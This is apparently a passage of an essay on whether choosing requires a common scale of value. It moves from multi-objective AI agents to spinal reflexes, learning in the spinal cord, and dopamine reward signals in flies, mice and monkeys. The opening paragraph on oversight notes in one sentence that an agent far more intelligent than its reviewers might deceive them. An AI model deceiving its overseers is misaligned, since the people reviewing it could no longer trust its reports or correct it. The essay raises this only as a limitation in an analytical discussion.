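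One proposed agent has separate objectives for its task and for things such as safety. It learns a set of policies and lets a person choose among them and review the results. If something goes wrong, the agent can report which objective it sacrificed and for which other one, while a scalar agent can only report that its action had the highest value. The agent with separate objectives can also recognise a trade-off it has never faced. If a parrot got loose in an automated factory, for example, the agent could notice that it had never had to weigh an animal's life against lost production, and then ask a person what to do or shut down safely.

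A defender of scalar rewards could rightly answer that a designer can subtract a penalty for harm from the pebble reward. An agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum of pebbles and safety will behave the same way whether its designer adds the two before training or after it. A vector also leaves out any objective that the designer forgot. Keeping the rewards separate still helps oversight, because a reviewer can then inspect and change the trade-off much more easily. Vamplew and colleagues admit that an agent far more intelligent than its reviewers might deceive them anyway.

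*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* makes a related argument for goals with an optimal range, like the body's setpoints. An agent with such goals has less reason to push any of them to an extreme. This is a good reason to limit rewards, but the limits don't depend on having several rewards. A single reward that stopped rising after a hundred pebbles would also be limited, and an agent with ten separate rewards that rose without limit could still pursue all ten to extremes.

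## Spinal reflexes and other control without a central value

An animal whose brain has lost contact with its legs can still select one leg movement at a time. In a *spinal animal*, an experimenter has cut through the spinal cord, so no nerve signals pass between the brain and the part of the cord below the cut. The animal feels no pain below the cut, and any common scale of value in its brain can't guide its hind legs. The legs still pull away from a pinprick, scratch irritated skin and make stepping movements. When two of these movements conflict, one usually happens without interference from the other.

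These movements are reflexes. In a *reflex arc*, a sensory neuron carries a signal from the skin or a muscle into the spinal cord. There it excites a motor neuron, directly or through other neurons, and the motor neuron makes a muscle contract. The International Brain Research Organization's *The History of Reflexes Part 2* (2018) describes how Charles Sherrington began his 1906 book on the nervous system with the simple reflex, which he considered the most basic unit of coordination in a spinal animal, and then turned to how reflexes combine.

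A spinal animal's cord doesn't work exactly as it did before the cut. Its reflexes are weak at first, and they take much longer to recover in some species than in others. The knee jerk usually came back within a quarter of an hour in rabbits, but it was sometimes absent for a month or so in Sherrington's monkeys. Experiments on spinal animals therefore show what the cord can do alone, which may differ from what it does in an intact animal.

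### Scratching or withdrawing

In spinal dogs, Sherrington studied two reflexes that use the same muscles in different ways. When he irritated the skin of the shoulder, the hind leg on that side scratched, and the muscle that flexes the hip contracted about four times a second. When he applied a painful kind of stimulus to the hind foot, the same muscle contracted steadily and drew the foot up.

He then applied both stimuli at once. While the leg was scratching, he stimulated the foot, and the leg stopped scratching and drew up. He kept irritating the shoulder throughout, so the scratching returned when he stopped stimulating the foot. He saw no compromise between the two movements.

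Stimulating the opposite hind foot also stopped the scratching, but by a different mechanism. It triggered a reflex that straightens the scratching leg and inhibits the motor neurons that would flex it. The Nobel Prize website's *Sir Charles Sherrington* dates the discovery of such inhibition in mammals to 1892, when experiments on the hind leg showed that the extensor muscles relaxed as the flexors contracted.

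When both stimuli were fairly strong, the leg usually withdrew, but strong irritation of the shoulder could replace a weak withdrawal with scratching. Reflexes that respond to damage generally had an advantage over others, and those that maintain posture were the easiest to interrupt.

Fatigue also affected which reflex prevailed. A reflex grew weaker under continuous stimulation, and scratching tired much sooner than withdrawal. A tired withdrawal reflex gave way to scratching more easily than a fresh one did. Flexors that no longer responded to stimulation of the foot still contracted when the dog scratched, so the muscles weren't exhausted. When Sherrington moved the irritation a few centimetres along the skin, the dog scratched again with little sign of fatigue. He attributed the fatigue to connections inside the spinal cord and thought it useful because it keeps any one reflex from occupying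 the muscles for too long. An animal with such reflexes can alternate between activities without comparing how much it needs each one.

Sherrington concluded that all these influences acted through the intensity of each reaction. This resembles the simplest rule for choosing among competing modules, which is that the strongest wins. But the strength of a reflex depends on the stimulus and the state of the spinal cord, and no part of the cord has to estimate how much the movement will benefit the animal.

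A competition of this kind can end in a tie. Some jellyfish move their mouth tube towards the spot where they are touched. When the physiologist Albrecht Bethe stimulated one on two opposite sides at once, the tube moved towards the stronger stimulus. When the two were equally strong, it stayed where it was, like Buridan's ass. Sherrington thought such a tie would be much harder to produce in a vertebrate, because two reflexes are difficult to balance exactly in a more complicated nervous system.

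### Reflexes that add up

Some reflexes reinforce each other. Sherrington made a dog scratch by applying two stimuli together, 8 centimetres apart on its shoulder, each too weak to make it scratch alone. Weak stimulation of the skin of the foot and of the nerve from a hamstring muscle combined in the same way to make the leg withdraw.

Rats value sugar and brain stimulation more together than apart, and Shizgal and Conover inferred from this that the two share the property of being rewarding. The signals from the dog's foot and hamstring also add up, so they must share something too, but it may be only that they excite the same motor neurons. Adding up is good evidence that two signals converge somewhere in the nervous system, but further evidence is needed to show that they represent value. Shizgal and Conover had some, since their rats would work for either reward, but the adding up supports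 their inference less than it appears to.

Reflexes can also be accurately aimed. A spinal frog wipes an irritant off its back with its hind foot. The physiologist H. E. Hering found that the foot still reached the right place after he had cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from the wiping leg, so the signal from the irritated skin was enough to direct the foot. If the irritant is on the foot instead, the frog pulls the foot away. The location of the irritant determines which movement the frog makes, so the frog doesn't need to assign values to wiping and withdrawing.

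In the 1980s, Paul Stein and his colleagues studied three forms of scratching in spinal turtles. Each form uses a different part of the hind leg to reach a different region of the body. A single stimulus near the border between two regions could produce either form or a blend of both. In some blends the turtle switched smoothly from one form to the other on successive strokes, and in others it rubbed with both parts of the leg in each stroke cycle. Sharing muscles therefore doesn't always force an animal to choose between movements. A blend of scratching and withdrawing would be useless, but a blend of two scratches can still reach the irritated spot.

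### Learning from shocks without a brain

The reflexes described so far don't depend on whether their results are good or bad. Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998), in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, tested whether a rat's isolated spinal cord could learn from a movement's results. This is the closest known case to a local reward signal that no brain combines with others.

The experimenters cut each rat's spinal cord in the upper back and placed the rat in a tube with its hind legs hanging freely. They taped an electrode to one paw. When the *master* rat's leg extended, the electrode touched salt water below it, closing a circuit that shocked a muscle in the leg. The shock made the leg flex, which lifted the electrode and ended the shock. A second, *yoked* rat received shocks at the same moments and for the same length of time as the master, whatever the position of its own leg.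 *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* describes the usual design, in which experimenters randomly assign three rats to be the master, the yoked rat and a control that receives no shocks.

The time each leg spends in the water can be a misleading measure of learning. Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012) explain this problem, which had led critics to reject similar experiments, in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*. Suppose neither rat learns anything, and every shock jerks the leg upwards. The master gets a shock as soon as its leg touches the water. The yoked rat's leg may touch the water first and stay there until the master's leg comes down. The master's leg would then spend less time in the water, even though the master had learned nothing.

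They therefore measured how long each flexion lasted, using this formula for each minute:

average flexion = (60 − seconds in the water) / (number of flexions + 1)

Over 30 minutes, the masters' flexions grew steadily longer, while those of the yoked rats did not. If the masters had been reacting mechanically, they would have flexed more often than their yoked partners, so their flexions would have tended to be shorter. For example, if a leg dips into the water 20 times in a minute for a tenth of a second each, the average flexion is 58/21, or about 2.8 seconds. If it dips only five times, the average is 59.5/6, or about 9.9 seconds.

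The effect also lasted. When the experimenters later gave all the rats shocks that depended on leg position, the former masters learned faster than rats that had never had a shock. The yoked rats failed to learn at all, even though their legs flexed more often than the other rats' and so gave them plenty of opportunities to learn.

The rats did not learn when the experimenters delayed both the start and the end of each shock by 100 milliseconds. Delaying only the start also disrupted learning, but delaying only the end had no effect. The rats' legs therefore stayed up because extending them started a shock, not because flexing them stopped one.

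Grau and colleagues suggest that the cord's learning may consist of a reflex gaining a new trigger. A master's shock always begins when the leg is in about the same position. After enough repetitions, the signals that indicate this position could trigger a flexion by themselves, so the leg would start to lift before it reached the water. This explanation is simpler than saying that the cord learned to avoid something bad, because the cord doesn't have to represent how bad the shock is. Grau and colleagues also stress how limited this learning is. An experimenter can't use the same shock to train either flexion or extension at will, or train the same movement with various kinds of reward. The shock must also be the right strength, because rats soon stop responding to weak shocks and respond mechanically to very strong ones.

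These results make the ability to learn a less reliable sign of represented values than Spurrett suggests, because the spinal cord's learning can be explained without such values.

Shocks to one part of the body can affect learning in another. Six minutes of shocks that a rat couldn't control, about 180 in all, prevented its leg from learning for up to 48 hours, and shocks to the other leg or the tail had the same effect. The earlier shocks reduced the spinal cord's general ability to learn. They weren't weighed against anything when the leg moved, so this isn't a trade-off between the tail and the leg.

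The memory isn't necessarily in the cord either. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024) report in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* that after 30 minutes of training, the rat's leg stayed flexed even when they numbed the cord, cut the nerve to the leg, or removed the part of the cord that the rat had needed for learning. Training had made the muscle more responsive to acetylcholine, the chemical that motor neurons use to activate it. But RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* (2024) describes later experiments that identified one group of spinal neurons needed for learning a new adjustment and another needed for recalling it. Where a spinal animal stores what it has learned may depend on the task.

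A reflex can also retain the effects of a value represented elsewhere. *Metaplasticity and behavior* describes experiments in which animals received food for making a stretch reflex stronger. The brain had connected the reflex with food, but the reflex stayed stronger after the experimenters cut the spinal cord and the brain could no longer influence it. Natural selection could similarly give a reflex a useful strength without the animal representing what the movement was worth.

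### Leeches and sea slugs

Intact animals can also settle conflicts without comparing the options. A medicinal leech usually swims, crawls or shortens its body when touched, but it ignores most touches while feeding on blood. Quentin Gaudry and William Kristan traced this to the neurons that detect touch. These neurons still respond during a meal, but they pass on a weaker signal, an effect that depends on serotonin. Feeding thus weakens the touch signal before it can trigger a competing behavior.

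Gaudry, Kristan and their colleagues later compared several species of leech and found that the blood-feeding species ignored touches to most of the body during a meal, while the meat-eating species stopped eating and moved away. One possible reason is that blood meals are large and hard to get, so a leech loses more by abandoning one. If so, natural selection has fitted each species' response to the value of its meals and the danger of staying, and the individual leech doesn't have to compare the two.

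A hormone stops the sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* from feeding while it lays eggs. At other times its feeding is much more flexible. When Rhanor Gillette and his colleagues exposed these slugs to food chemicals at different concentrations, hungry slugs started to bite at lower concentrations than well-fed ones. Concentrations too low to make a slug bite often made it turn away, perhaps because pursuing weak signs of food takes energy and risks meeting another predator. Noxious chemicals also usually made slugs turn away, but the hungriest slugs often tried to eat the source.

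Hunger, taste and pain therefore jointly determine whether the slug feeds. This is a graded competition, unlike the strict override that settles another of the slug's conflicts. Gillette and colleagues described it as a simple calculation of costs and benefits. That description fits the behavior well, but a network in which hunger lowers the threshold for biting could produce the same behavior without separately representing a cost or a benefit.

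### The exchange rate hidden in a competition

A graded competition always implies some rate of exchange. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a spinal dog's foot and shoulder together and adjusts the strengths until the leg withdraws half the time and scratches the other half. If 1 unit of stimulation to the foot balances 3 units to the shoulder, the exchange rate is 1 to 3. Conover and Shizgal used the same method with sugar and brain stimulation.

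An exchange rate for each pair of reflexes doesn't guarantee a common scale for all of them. Take a third reflex, the one that straightens the leg, and suppose that 1 unit of shoulder stimulation balances 2 units of the stimulus for straightening. On a common scale, 1 unit to the foot would have to balance 3 × 2 = 6 units of that stimulus. But suppose it balances only 4. Now apply these three stimuli, two at a time:

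- foot 1 against shoulder 2.9: the leg withdraws, because it would take 3 to balance the foot
- shoulder 2.9 against straightening 5: the leg scratches, because it would take 5.8 to balance the shoulder
- straightening 5 against foot 1: the leg straightens, because 4 would be enough to balance the foot

If withdrawing beat scratching, scratching beat straightening, and straightening beat withdrawing, no single measure of strength could describe the circle. It could arise if each pair of reflexes had its own inhibitory connections, because the balance point for one pair, where neither reflex wins, would then place no limit on the others. If each reflex instead sent a single strength to one shared stage, and the strongest won, the three balance points would have to be consistent with one another. Sherrington found that each of these reflexes could interrupt either of the others, but telling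 whether they share a scale would require exact measurements of all three balance points.

Even a consistent set of rates would give only the strengths at which the stimuli balance. A rate of 1 to 3 doesn't mean that an injured foot is three times as harmful as an itch. The rates also change with fatigue, so a prick that balanced an itch of 3 at first might balance only an itch of 2 a minute later. An observer constructing an as-if scale for the dog's reflexes would have to account for what its legs had been doing.

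A strict override has no balance point. If no amount of food can make an egg-laying slug eat, no finite exchange rate relates the food to the eggs, as under a lexical ordering. But an experimenter can test only a limited range of stimuli, so a seemingly absolute override may be a very high exchange rate. For example, a leech that ignores a touch might still respond to a serious wound.

### What this refutes

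A spinal dog withdraws its foot when the experimenter stimulates it, and would presumably do so even if the movement did no good. A defender of the common currency could therefore object that this evidence is irrelevant because reflexes don't involve rewards. That is a fair objection to treating the dog as an agent that has several rewards and doesn't combine them. But the argument from shared muscles applies to any competing behaviours, whether or not they bring rewards. The feeding leech and the egg-laying slug select a behaviour without comparing it with its rival on a single scale, so choosing doesn't in itself require a represented common scale.

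The graded reflexes are weaker counterexamples. They need no central value, but the signals that compete for the motor neurons might amount to a small common scale. A harder prick usually threatens more damage, so a stronger signal from the foot carries some information about how useful withdrawing would be. If that information also helps to select the movement, the signal comes close to meeting both conditions for a represented scale. Fatigue is the best reason to resist this description. When the dog's withdrawal reflex tires and scratching takes over, the threat to the foot hasn't changed, so the weakening of the reflex doesn't track a change in value.

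The claim that choosing *consistently* requires a single scale of value is easier to defend, because the scale only has to describe the choices. An animal can choose consistently by following a fixed order of priorities, without representing any values, and an observer can usually still find numbers that describe its choices. If reflexes overrode one another in a circle, no such numbers would exist, but the choices would also be inconsistent, as the claim predicts.

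### When local control is good enough

Local control is less *efficient* the more the right movement depends on things that the local circuit can't detect. It works well when the danger is urgent and one response is nearly always right. Some crabs, for example, shed a leg when something pulls on it violently. This improves the crab's chance of escape, and it would gain little from weighing that chance against the loss of a leg each time.

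Local control can also adapt to circumstances if the relevant information is available locally. Experimenters have trained cats with cut spinal cords to step on a treadmill, and the cats adjusted to its speed. As Grau and colleagues describe, the same touch on the top of the paw has different effects in these cats at different points in a step. A leg that is swinging forward flexes, which helps lift the paw over an obstacle, while a leg that is moving backward extends. The cord needs only information about where the leg is in its cycle, which comes from the leg itself.

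Local control works less well when the relevant information is elsewhere in the nervous system. During the breeding season, an intact male frog clasps a female and rejects other objects, even if an experimenter wraps them in a female's skin. A spinal male clasps anything that rubs against its chest. If an experimenter cuts a crayfish's nerve cords just behind its mouth, the claws still carry food accurately to the mouth, but the mouth may refuse it, and no signal of the refusal can reach the claws.

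A deer deciding whether to visit the pool has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The value of the trip depends on its thirst, its hunger, the distance and the wolves, and no circuit that controls a single leg receives all this information. A simple fixed override would make the deer flee from a slight risk even when it was dying of thirst. The slug's adjustable threshold is better, because hunger can change how much pain the slug will tolerate. With many needs and many actions, each need would have to adjust the threshold for each action it affected.

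The number of connections also grows quickly. If each of 20 behaviours could directly inhibit every other, the animal would need 20 × 19 = 380 one-way connections. If each behaviour instead sent one signal to a central switch and received one back, 40 would be enough. In *Modelling Natural Intelligence*, Prescott gives a related account of how central control evolved. Jellyfish largely manage without specialised mechanisms for selecting actions. In animals with two-sided bodies, conflicts between different parts of the body may have forced a central cluster of neurons to evolve, and the resources that connections require may have favoured central switches as vertebrate brains grew. Saving connections is a reason to bring competing signals together, but it is not enough reason to measure them all by their value, because a central switch can follow a fixed order of priorities.

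## Animals with several separate reward signals

A central switch can follow a fixed order of priorities, but many animals also learn from experience how much reward an action brings. In mammals and insects, much of this learning depends on *dopamine*, a chemical that some neurons release and that changes how strongly other neurons connect. If dopamine carried only one reward signal, that signal would already combine the rewards from food and water when the animal learned from them. Recent evidence suggests that dopamine neurons carry several signals, although the animal may still combine them later.

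### One error signal for the whole brain

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice. An unexpected drop of juice set off a burst of activity. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the light set off the burst and the juice no longer did. If the juice then didn't come, the neurons briefly fired less than usual.

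A *reward prediction error* would behave in the same way. It is the reward received minus the reward expected. A monkey that expects 0.3 millilitres of juice and gets 0.5 has an error of +0.2, and one that gets nothing has an error of −0.3. To explain the response to the light, the error also has to include changes in what the animal expects later:

δ = r + γV(x′) − V(x)

Here r is the reward at this step, V(x) is the value of the animal's previous situation, and V(x′) is the value of its current one. The light raises the expected future reward, so the error is positive before any juice arrives. The animal learns by adjusting V(x) to remove a small fraction of the error.

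In the older picture, dopamine neurons broadcast one such number to much of the brain. These neurons are few, their fibres branch widely, and most of them responded alike in simple experiments. Juechems and Summerfield mention that some researchers called them the "reward retina", as if they sensed reward directly. Experiments on learning also seemed to fit. If an animal already expects one unpleasant outcome after a light, and experimenters then add a tone to the light, the animal learns less about the tone, even if a different unpleasant outcome now follows. A single error would explain this, because it would be small when the animal expected something bad and got something about equally bad.

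Experiments in more complex settings found dopamine neurons that respond to other features of a task, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine. The anatomy is also less of an obstacle to separate signals than it once seemed. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) cites measurements showing that the fibres of one dopamine neuron reach on average only 2.7% of the striatum, the main region that receives dopamine, on their side of the brain. The dopamine they release probably acts only within about a thousandth of a millimetre of where it is released.

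Separate reward signals are compatible with prediction errors, since each signal could be an error of its own. The commentary *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) describes recent experiments that support the prediction-error account, provided the error depends on what the animal believes is happening.

A single error does require a single reward, however. There are three stages at which an animal could merge food and water:

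- **registering** a reward, when the body or brain detects that food or water has arrived
- **learning**, when the brain updates what it expects from a place or an action
- **choosing**, when the animal commits itself to one action

Combining reward signals early discards information that later stages might need. Signals that are separate at first may or may not be combined later, so evidence that an animal registers or learns about rewards separately doesn't show that it chooses without a common scale.

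### Separate neurons in the fruit fly

The clearest evidence for separate reward signals comes from fruit flies. A fly learns about odours in a part of its brain called the mushroom body, where different dopamine neurons supply different compartments. Experimenters can switch chosen neurons on or off with heat or light. If switching them on while the fly smells an odour makes it approach that odour later, their activity can stand in for a reward. The fly needs those neurons to learn from the real reward if switching them off during training prevents learning.

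In 2012, Chang Liu, Hiromu Tanimoto and their colleagues applied both tests to sugar. Activating one cluster of dopamine neurons could replace sugar as the reward. Blocking the cluster impaired the flies' learning from sugar but not their reflexive response to it, so the flies could still detect it.

Suewei Lin and colleagues reported in 2014 that thirsty flies need a different group of neurons, numbering fewer than 40, to learn which odour comes with water. In 2015, Wolf Huetteroth and colleagues found that sugar alone produces more than one reward signal. Some dopamine neurons signal its sweet taste and produce a short-lived memory, while others are needed for a lasting memory of its nutritional value. When the experimenters created these memories artificially, the short-lived memory formed in well-fed flies, but the lasting one formed only in hungry flies.

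Flies also have separate neurons for punishment. In 2009, Adam Claridge-Chang and colleagues showed that activating a cluster of 12 dopamine neurons with light could teach flies to avoid an odour without any electric shock.

Flies therefore register these rewards separately and learn about them in at least partly separate places. They also use what they have learned according to need. Bhagyashree Senapati and colleagues found in 2019 that a signalling molecule released in hungry and thirsty flies inhibits some dopamine neurons and activates others. This helps thirsty flies act on their memories of water and hungry flies on their memories of sugar.

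These experiments mostly trained flies with one kind of reward at a time, so they don't show how a fly that is both hungry and thirsty chooses between an odour that predicts sugar and one that predicts water. Also, not every dopamine neuron signals reward. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* points out that dopamine also helps to regulate movement, sleep and mating in flies.

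### Signals from the stomach and the blood

Mammals also register food and water separately. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, recorded dopamine neurons in the midbrain of thirsty mice that could drink freely for five minutes. About 22% of the neurons became active while the mice licked. About ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was gone, 39% became active. Very salty water, which dehydrates a mouse, produced only the early response. Water put straight into the stomach produced the late response, so the late response tracked the body's recovery from dehydration.

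Liquid food in the stomach also activated some dopamine neurons, but how strongly a neuron responded to food was unrelated to how strongly it responded to water. The mice could learn to prefer one of two fluids purely because it rehydrated them better, but not if the experimenters silenced the midbrain dopamine neurons after each drink. The silencing targeted these neurons in general, so it doesn't show that learning about water depends specifically on the neurons that track it. Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025), in *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, have since identified a dopamine pathway specialised for learning about the nutrients in food.

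Delayed signals like these may be the real reward. In *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) argue that an animal stays interested in a food because its body generates a signal during digestion, without the animal's awareness. Tastes and smells only predict this signal, which reflects resources such as energy, nutrients and water and varies in strength with the animal's internal state.

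The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls argued in *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* (2021) that flavour is the reward and that signals from the gut only adjust its value through learning. Food delivered directly into the stomach doesn't reinforce an action unless the amount is large, partly because the effect comes too slowly for each small portion to reward the action before it. However, the review *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors* describes animals that worked to stimulate the nerve cells linking the upper gut to the right side of the brainstem. This stimulation raised dopamine signalling in the striatum, while stimulating the matching cells on the left did not. A signal from the gut can evidently be rewarding, though artificial stimulation is much more abrupt than digestion.

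In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) cite Weber and colleagues as evidence that several independent reward pathways run from inside the body to the dopamine neurons. The mouse recordings are more direct evidence, because they show that water and food activate largely different neurons. But the brain could still combine these separate signals into a single scale at a later stage.

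### Different features of one reward

Hamidi and Deacon also cite a model that Lee and colleagues published in 2024, but it has a different kind of separate signal. It explains recordings from mice that ran through a virtual maze, saw towers on the left and right, and earned a reward by turning towards the side with more towers. During the run, some dopamine neurons responded to the mouse's position, some to the direction of its view and some to towers on one side. At the end, nearly all of them responded to the reward.

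In the model, each neuron computes a prediction error from only a few features of the situation. Suppose that a mouse's expected reward is the sum of a part due to its position and a part due to the towers. As the mouse runs forward past another tower, the position part rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and the tower part from 0.30 to 0.40. Ignoring discounting, one neuron's error is 0.05 and another's is 0.10. These add up to 0.15, the same error that a single signal would have given.

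The recordings also showed, as predicted, that neurons preferring towers on one side responded more strongly when a new tower confirmed that this side was ahead than when the side was behind. A simple response to the sight of a tower would not have shown this difference. Later work also fits the model. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports dopamine signals in one part of the striatum that respond to particular visual features, though these responses might come from elsewhere in the brain.

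Lee and colleagues' model does not support separate reward channels, because all its neurons receive a share of the same scalar reward and their errors add up to the standard reward prediction error. The model undermines the idea that every dopamine neuron carries the same signal, but not the idea that rewards are combined into a single measure of value.

### The reward bases model

Millidge and colleagues' model does have separate reward channels. An animal that uses it learns in parallel how much food, water and so on to expect, and takes its needs into account only when it acts. The model has three steps:

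1. Each type of reward *i* has its own signal, rᵢ. A visit to the pool might give 4 for water and 0 for food.
2. Each type has its own prediction error, δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x), which updates only the expected value for that type.
3. When the animal chooses, it multiplies each expected value by its current need for that reward, mᵢ, and adds the results: V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose a deer makes one trip each evening and nothing follows it, so each error is just the reward received minus the reward expected. The deer moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards what it finds. After one visit to the pool, it expects 0.4 of water there, after two it expects 0.76, and eventually it expects nearly 4. It learns in the same way that the meadow brings 5 of food. Its needs then determine how it ranks the two places:

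| | Meadow | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Expected food | 5 | 0 |
| Expected water | 0 | 4 |
| Total when hungry (food × 1, water × 0.5) | 5 | 2 |
| Total when thirsty (food × 0.2, water × 1) | 1 | 4 |

When the deer becomes thirsty, it immediately prefers the pool. A deer that had stored only the totals it learned while hungry would still value the meadow at 5 and the pool at 2. If it always went to the place with the higher stored value, it would make 14 disappointing trips to the meadow before the meadow's value fell below 2.

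Real animals can adjust as quickly as the first deer. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that one lever signalled a squirt of sugar solution and another a squirt of disgustingly salty water. They gave the rats drugs that imitate a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before tasting the salt again. In the reward bases model, the rats had already learned how much salt to expect. If they expected 3 units and their need for salt changed from −1 to +1, the lever's value changed from −3 to +3.

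Other explanations are possible. A rat could plan by remembering that the lever brings salt and working out what salt is now worth. Millidge and colleagues accept that mammals may also do this, but they point out that animals without a cortex adapt their behaviour to their needs too. An agent could instead include its hunger and thirst in its description of the situation, as the thirsty deer did earlier, but it might then have to experience salt while short of it before it could value salt. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model has a similar limitation, because it learns a single overall value.

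A third alternative, the *successor representation*, stores how often each situation tends to lead to each of the others, and can use this to calculate values for any set of rewards. It is more flexible but needs much more memory. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three kinds of object, it stored 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, while the reward bases model stored 36 × 3 = 108 and performed about as well. To use less memory in this way, the reward bases model requires knowing in advance which kinds of reward will matter. That is more reasonable for salt and water than for what a person may want next year.

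### Juice and banana neurons

If the model is right, some dopamine neurons should respond to the type of reward as well as its value. Millidge and colleagues found only one published experiment that could test this in single neurons. Armin Lak and colleagues had recorded 19 dopamine neurons in a monkey while it saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. The monkey's choices had already shown how much it valued each reward.

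In 7 of the 19 neurons, the response depended on the type of reward as well as on its value. Chance would produce about one such neuron. One neuron's response differed clearly between large and small amounts of juice but hardly at all between amounts of banana. It fired less than usual at the picture for the larger piece of banana, which was the monkey's second-favourite reward. Across all the neurons, the response to the best juice reward was unrelated to the response to the best banana reward, whereas a single broadcast error would have made the two rise and fall together.

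The separation was only partial, however. All 19 neurons responded more strongly to more valuable rewards, and most seemed to carry a mixture of juice and banana errors. Millidge and colleagues showed in a simulated network that such mixtures need not prevent the brain from learning separate values. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* also finds that widely branching dopamine fibres could in principle carry several errors at once. Both results show only that separate learning is possible, and recordings of 19 neurons from one monkey are weak evidence for a theory about mammals in general.

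Other recordings required a change to the model. In rats that had just eaten their fill of one of two rewards, the lever for that reward triggered less dopamine release, even on the first trial afterwards. Millidge and colleagues therefore scaled the prediction errors by need too. Learning speed then depends on the square of the need, so a deer that is half as thirsty learns about water a quarter as fast. This may save energy, but it makes the model less flexible, because a deer with no need for water would learn nothing from finding a pool.

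In both versions, the animal merges its rewards when it chooses. The total V is a single number, and the animal's needs set the weight of each reward in it. Measuring food in tenths of a unit would change the deer's choices unless the weight on food changed too. If the deer's needs never changed, it would assign the same values as an animal that had merged its rewards from the start. The model is therefore a good argument for learning about rewards separately, but if it describes real brains correctly, they represent a common currency when they choose.

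### Mice that are both hungry and thirsty

A deer that was about equally hungry and thirsty would keep alternating between food and water if it followed the reward bases model and always took the option with the higher total. Each drink would make food slightly more attractive, and each meal would make water more attractive. The hungry and thirsty mice that Richman and colleagues studied instead made long runs of the same choice, although both spouts were equally easy to reach and switching took almost no effort.

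Richman and colleagues found that the mice's choices fitted none of three simple strategies: satisfying one need completely before the other, always serving the greater need, or choosing at random. The mice repeated the same choice in runs that averaged about 16 choices. The lengths of these runs matched a process in which the mouse has a small chance of switching each time, however long the run has already lasted. If a mouse had a 90% chance of repeating each choice, slightly below the actual rate when the mice's needs were balanced, it would have about a 35% chance of making ten repeats in a row, compared with 0.1% if each choice were a coin toss.

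Adding a bonus for continuing the current activity would produce runs, but their lengths would be predictable. Suppose hunger and thirst both start at 10, each reward reduces the matching need by 0.5, and the current activity gets a bonus of 2. A mouse that starts with water will take 5 drinks, then 10 portions of food, then 10 drinks, and so on. The real runs varied unpredictably in length, and the rewards a mouse had already collected had no significant effect on how long its next run lasted. The choice process therefore needs some randomness as well as persistence.

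The experimenters also used light to activate neurons that produce thirst, for ten seconds at a time, in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. This made the mice more likely to switch from food to water, though sometimes they kept eating. Mice that switched tended to keep drinking for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

Recordings from across the brain suggest that activity related to the mouse's next choice persists between trials during a run. In about 20% of the neurons, activity in the second before a trial contained information about whether the mouse would choose food or water, even though the mouse didn't yet know that a choice was coming. This activity predicted the choice less accurately just before a switch.

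Richman and colleagues model the state of the brain as a ball rolling on a surface with one hollow for food and another for water. Hunger deepens the food hollow, thirst deepens the water hollow, and random jolts occasionally knock the ball from one to the other. The mouse chooses whichever reward matches the ball's position when the odour arrives. In the model, a switch becomes more likely the longer the mouse waits between choices, because the ball has had more time to move. The mice showed this pattern, though the fit was only moderate. A fixed bonus with fresh randomness at each choice would not explain the pattern, because waiting would make no difference.

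These results are strong evidence against a rule that the higher value always wins, at least for mice in this situation, but they are much weaker evidence against a common scale. The model has no step that compares the two hollows and picks the deeper one, but their depths together determine how the mouse divides its time. An observer could therefore find the levels of hunger and thirst at which the mouse splits its time evenly, and treat them as if they set an exchange rate between the two needs.

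### Rolls's common scale without a common currency

Rolls accepts that rewards must compete on comparable terms but denies that the brain converts them into one currency. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, estimates that there may be about 100 primary rewards and punishers, such as sweet taste, pleasant touch and pain, each specified by different genes. An animal doesn't need a separate reward signal for everything it lacks. For example, an animal short of a particular nutrient can learn to prefer a flavour because it feels better after eating the food (Rolls, 2023, *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*).

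He argues that evolution has scaled these rewards to roughly the same range, so that each sometimes wins. An animal that always chose food over water would die of thirst, and one that always chose food over sex would leave no offspring. As support, he cites brain imaging in which responses to pleasant tastes and to pleasant warmth covered a similar range. But the rewards stay distinct, because an animal has to know which reward it is pursuing to choose a suitable action. They also lose their value separately, so a person who has eaten enough of one food may still want another, or a drink.

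Each reward can sometimes determine what an animal does without having the same range as the others, which weakens the argument from evolution. If eating reduces the value of food to nearly zero, a thirsty animal will choose water after a large meal, even if the value of water never rises above 3 on a scale where food can reach 10. Equal ranges would also create the same problem as rescaling every channel from 0 to 1, because the worst possible itch would count as much as the worst possible thirst. An animal needs reasonable exchange rates between its rewards to survive, and equal ranges don't guarantee them.

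Much of the disagreement about a common currency is over what the term means. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defines it as a single dimension that represents which options are better and by how much. By this definition, Rolls's scaled rewards already form a currency if the animal compares their sizes when it chooses. Similarly, *Mechanisms of competitive selection* argues that an orderly comparison needs a shared scale, and that this scale could simply be the neurons' firing rate and can exist within the circuit that makes the selection.

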